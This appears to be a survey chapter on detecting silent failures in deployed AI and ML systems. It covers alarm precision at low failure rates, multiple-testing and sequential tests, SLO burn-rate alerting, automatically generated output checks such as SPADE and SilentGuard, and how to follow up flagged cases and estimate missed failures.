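The 87% has a different weakness, because it is mostly a judgement about whether the new checks would stop a similar failure. New kinds of silent failure also kept appearing at about the same rate. Still, some of the new checks look well suited to their purpose. After one job did not run because nobody had scheduled it, Wu built a program that compares the jobs that should run with the jobs actually scheduled. It needs no labels and would catch the same mistake in any job.

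The study covers one system with one owner, who may read his messages more carefully than most people. He and Claude, which helped him build the system, investigated and classified the incidents, and no independent reviewer checked their work. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so the longest failure may have lasted more than 60 days. The percentages are a poor guide to other systems, but the individual incidents are useful because Wu published a detailed account of each.

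### Flat accuracy and shrinking variety

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes seven ways in which live agent systems fail while their usual measurements look healthy. In one, a recommendation system began to show people more and more of the same content. Its accuracy hardly changed because it scored each recommendation separately, and the team took one to two weeks to notice. Pandey gives no data from this system, but simulates a similar decline over five weeks with 100 outputs a week:

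| Week | Kinds of output | Accuracy | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 |

Pandey set the flat accuracy in advance, so it is not a finding. The simulation shows only that a measure of variety can fall while accuracy stays the same. Bajaj nevertheless cites the simulated figures as empirical data. She also discloses that Pandey labeled incidents for her study.

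The entropy score, which is meant to measure variety, misses much of the decline. It is higher in week 4, when there were eight kinds of output, than in week 1, when there were 20. Pandey divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of kinds, apparently counting only those that appeared that week, so eight equally common kinds score as high as 20 would. Dividing by the logarithm of 20 every week would give about 0.68 in week 4 and 0.32 in week 5. Counting the kinds of output would also have shown the decline.

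Low variety is only weak evidence of failure, even when it is measured correctly. A shop's recommendations may narrow in December because most customers want presents, and an agent that answers questions about one product recall should repeat itself.

Another of Pandey's cases is stronger evidence. A service that decided whether employees could open certain files received requests both from a website and directly from other software. The same request sometimes got a different decision depending on how it arrived. Each route looked acceptable on its own, and the team found the problem by sending matching requests through both. If the person, file and rules are the same, two different decisions can't both be right. Pandey doesn't report how many pairs conflicted.

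## How should alarms be set and followed up?

In SILENT-Bench, about 90% of the main set of runs had failed. Failures are usually much rarer in a live service, so most flags there may be false alarms. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs and 1% of them fail. A check has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, similar to the internal-state monitor in SILENT-Bench.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
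|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Successful runs | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| All runs | 10,500 | 89,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,500 flags, 600 are real failures, a precision of 5.7%. At three minutes per flag, reviewers would spend 525 hours checking them all. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.2%, because the 9,900 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to 38% if recall stayed at 60%.

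MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges that each look for one kind of failure in its products' answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 judges raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 invented test cases, and only 24 were right. The team then told the judges to fail only clear and serious cases, chose a suitable model for each judge, and made 16 of them run several times and raise a flag only if every run agreed. These changes left 88 flags, of which 43 were right, raising precision from 0.6% to 49%.

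The improvement on new cases may be smaller, because the team tuned the judges on the same test cases. The team also reviewed the two sets of flags differently. The paper lists the 20 remaining flags for incomplete answers as correct in a note but as false alarms in the main text. The main text is probably right, because adding those 20 to the 30 confirmed flags for malformed or cut-off answers would give 50 correct flags, more than the reported total of 43.

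Requiring several runs to agree can also lower recall. If each of five runs independently detects a failure 90% of the time, all five will detect it only 59% of the time.

### Two hundred checks a day

An operator who runs many checks will get false alarms even if each check rarely raises one. Suppose there are 200 independent checks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on any day. The chance of at least one false alarm that day is

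1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

On average, there will be one false alarm every five days. This average holds even if the checks are not independent, but checks that read the same data tend to go off together, so the false alarms fall on fewer days.

Setting each check's chance of a false alarm to one in 20,000 instead would keep the daily chance of any false alarm below 1%, but the stricter thresholds would miss more real failures. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) suggests controlling the share of alerts that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This makes sense for a queue that people review during the day, but the chance of any false alarm matters more when an alarm wakes an engineer or stops the service.

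### How long a period should a total cover?

Totals over longer periods can reveal smaller errors, but they reveal them later. Suppose a check normally flags 5% of a company's 1,000 invoices a day. The table shows how much the rate must rise to exceed three standard errors:

| Period | Standard error (percentage points) | Rise needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 7 days | 0.26 | 0.8 |
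| 30 days | 0.13 | 0.4 |

A lasting rise from 5% to 6% is easy to miss on the first day but clear after a week. A monthly figure can miss a short fault. If a fault triples the rate from 5% to 15% for one day, the daily figure shows it at once, but the 30-day average rises by only 0.33 points, too little to set off the alarm.

Operators can set alarms that measure errors over several periods. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes this method for ordinary errors. If 99.9% of requests should succeed over 30 days, the service has an error allowance of 0.1%. An alarm based only on the last ten minutes could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. One based on the last 36 hours reacts less to brief spikes, but can keep sounding for 36 hours after engineers have fixed the problem. Google recommends alerting an engineer immediately if the service uses 2% of its 30-day allowance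 in one hour or 5% in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, an engineer can look at it the next working day.

Small services need more time or more data. With ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the month's allowance of failures. Google suggests adding artificial requests or combining related services. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) advises hospitals with fewer scans to consider longer periods.

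### Watching continuously

Checking the same figure repeatedly also produces false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a daily test at the usual 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect on the scores of an LLM judge that had not changed. A common statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one data set and 67% on another. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks, did so in only 3%.

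A sequential test works like a series of bets. Imagine a bettor who starts with €1 and bets that the check now flags more than 5% of invoices. Her money doubles with every flagged invoice and shrinks by about 5.3% with every other one. If the rate is still 5%, the bets are fair, because

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

She can't expect to make money from fair bets. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the chance of her money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the alarm goes off at €20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often somebody checks.

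If the rate is 10% from the start, she typically reaches €20 after about 145 invoices. But while the rate stays at 5%, her money tends to shrink. If the rate rose to 10% only after 10,000 normal invoices, she would need about 8,200 more invoices to recover and reach €20. Farran divides the first euro among many bets that start at different times, which would reduce the wait in this example to about 1,000 invoices.

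Unlike Farran's own monitor, the bets on the flag rate don't require the true outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) applies a sequential test to estimated errors. Its guarantee depends on the estimates marking good outputs as bad no more often in live use than in earlier tests.

These tests limit false alarms caused by chance, but a harmless change can still set them off. If the company takes on a supplier with unusual invoices, the true flag rate may rise even though the model works as well as before. For a service that will run for years, an operator may prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm in any given period, such as a month. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) describes a way to do this.

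A monitor doesn't need to wait before raising an alarm about a broken hard constraint. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that it can do so as soon as it detects an outcome that its model of normal behaviour rules out.

### Where do the rules come from?

Data engineers have long written rules by hand, such as limits on a customer's age, in validation tools like Great Expectations. Language models can now draft such rules. In an example from *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), one of four drafted rules used an operation that the tool doesn't support, and another flagged a correct first name. The paper's framework therefore filters the drafts before anyone uses them.

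Rules for a language model's text are harder to list in advance. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SPADE* that developers often reveal these rules when they edit their prompts. A developer whose film recommendations are too long may add "not exceeding 100 words" to the prompt. SPADE compares successive versions of the prompt and uses GPT-4 to turn each edit into a check. In this example, the check is a short program that counts words. For a vaguer instruction, such as "be concise", the check may use a language model to judge the text.

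This can produce far too many checks. A service that suggests outfits had 16 versions of its prompt, which led to 106 checks. Shankar and colleagues first removed every check that on its own flagged more than 25% of good outputs. The 67 that remained still flagged 88% of good outputs between them. SPADE therefore tests the checks as a set, which must flag at most 25% of good outputs and at least 60% of bad ones. It also tries to leave out checks that catch nothing new. The table shows four of the nine services in the study:

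| Service | Recall, checks tested singly | False alarm rate, checks tested singly | Recall, checks tested as a set | False alarm rate, checks tested as a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit suggestions | 97% | 88% | 62% | 22% |
| Summaries of earnings calls | 100% | 67% | 98% | 21% |
| Code reviews | 100% | 12% | 88% | 12% |
| Emails to new customers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The researchers chose and scored the checks on the same labeled outputs, about 75 per service, so the checks would probably do worse on new outputs. Bad outputs were also common in these data, at 41% for the outfit service. If only 1% of that service's outputs were bad, less than 3% of the outputs flagged by its chosen checks would be bad.

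Every prompt edit is also a reason to test the checks again. If the developer raises the word limit to 150, the old check will start to flag correct answers. In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts from developers and 12,623 matching rules to test how well language models write such rules.

For agents, software can learn rules from past runs. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, recorded what tools returned when they worked properly. For example, if a price appeared in at least three samples and was always positive, the software made it a rule that the price must be positive. It learned 15,041 rules from 400 tasks in under two seconds. The rules caught 79.6% of the hidden faults the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct tool results. An earlier version that checked only the data's format caught 55% of the faults and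 wrongly flagged 18% of correct results.

The 1.39% false alarm rate applies to each tool result, so an agent that makes ten tool calls has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. In a test based on Wu's list of incidents, the rules caught only 46% of faults outside the types they were designed to cover.

A rule learned from three samples deserves less trust than one that follows from logic. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, estimate a learned rule's false alarm rate as

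1/(n + 2)

where n is the number of sound examples on which it has held. A rule needs 98 examples to bring this estimate down to 1%. Their system, SilentGuard, also uses exact rules. For example, the number of database records that match a filter plus the number that don't must equal the total. If a result breaks a rule, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If the new result also fails, it withholds the result when the rule's estimated false alarm rate is at most 1%, and otherwise only warns the agent.

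Withholding the number prevented far more wrong answers than warning the agents about it. With planted faults and no protection, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A warning reduced this only to 70.1%, because the agents usually reported the number anyway. Withholding the number reduced it to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then answered that they could not determine the count. On new types of fault, 24.5% of answers were still wrong. Dip and colleagues found that 61 of 84 documented operations in public databases and similar services allow an exact check.

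An operator should sometimes break each rule on purpose, whatever its source, to see whether the alarm goes off. A check may be recording passes without running, as some of Wu's were.

### Following up an alarm

Before blaming the model, an operator should check the rule and the units, because a day of care, for example, may have been counted as an operation. The checker may also have changed. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a supplier had upgraded the judge model. A badly written rule can be worse than none. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a check on numbers that was right only 24% of the times it fired, although 56% of all the answers were wrong. The check sometimes counted list numbering and parts of dates as figures in the answer.

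To tell whether a judge has changed, Li suggests keeping a fixed set of outputs with human scores and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these old outputs, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The rescoring has to be frequent enough. With only 50 old outputs and one rescored for every 20 new ones, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 old outputs and one rescored for every five new ones, this never happened on the same data.

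If the rule and the units are right, the next task is to find the smallest set of outputs that conflict. Suppose a model has drawn four conclusions from a supplier's file:

- The order came before the delivery.
- The delivery came before the invoice.
- The invoice came before the payment.
- The payment came before the delivery.

These four statements can't all be true. We can remove one at a time and see whether the rest still conflict. Without the first, the other three still conflict, so at least one of them is wrong and we can set the first aside. Removing any one of those three resolves the conflict, so a person needs to check only those three.

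When a total is impossible, the operator can break it into smaller parts. For the €9.3 million in last year's invoice log, the operator could compare the invoices with the bank's payments by supplier, then by month for the suppliers with the largest gaps. This may leave a few hundred invoices to check instead of thousands.

Somebody then has to label a random sample of the flagged cases by reading the original documents. Picking the strangest cases would exaggerate the problem. If 30 of 50 sampled invoices are wrong, the error rate among all the flagged invoices is probably between about 46% and 74%. If nearly all are right, the fault is more likely to be in the log or the outside record.

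The labels also help the operator trace the cause by comparing wrong cases with right ones, to see whether the wrong ones share a software version, a file type or a supplier. SE-ML's practice guide *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs* recommends recording the model version and time with every pass and fail, which makes this comparison possible. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses an AI agent to do similar work on agents' logs. The agent is told to count a pattern across all runs, then compare smaller groups two or three times with different samples, and never to generalise from fewer than 20 runs.

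A failure may have several causes, so Wu looks for a trigger that started it, a flaw that spread it and a gap that hid it. For the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", the trigger was a badly encoded character, the flaw was a logging fault that put the error message among the summaries, and the gap was that no check caught it there. Fixing only the character would not have stopped the assistant from turning the next error message into news. Wu also found that problems he had fixed in only one place could come back within days.

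### What did the check miss?

To estimate how many failures the check missed, reviewers also have to label a random sample of the runs it did not flag. In the example of 100,000 runs, they would find the same 600 failures among the flagged runs whether the check had missed 40 others or 4,000.

This sample has to be large when failures are rare. The 400 missed failures are only 0.45% of the 89,500 unflagged runs, so a sample of 200 would contain none about 41% of the time. Finding none in 200 would still be consistent with about 1,340 missed failures, a recall of only 31%. A sample of 2,000 would contain about nine failures, from which the operator could estimate that the check had missed between about 180 and 770, for a recall between 44% and 77%.

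Labeling 2,000 runs takes a lot of work, but the operator can spread it over several months if the service and the check stay the same. Sampling more heavily where failures seem likely, such as among runs that ended in a hand-off to a human, also helps. If these runs are ten times as likely to be sampled, each failure found among them should count one tenth as much in the estimate as a failure found in other runs.

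Planted failures are a useful test but can't replace this sample. After MagicSchool changed its judges, they caught all 570 severe failures the team had planted. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that this result doesn't estimate recall in real use, because the team designed every case to be unmistakable. The team also tested some judges on very few cases, and a judge that catches 12 out of 12 could still miss about a quarter of similar failures.
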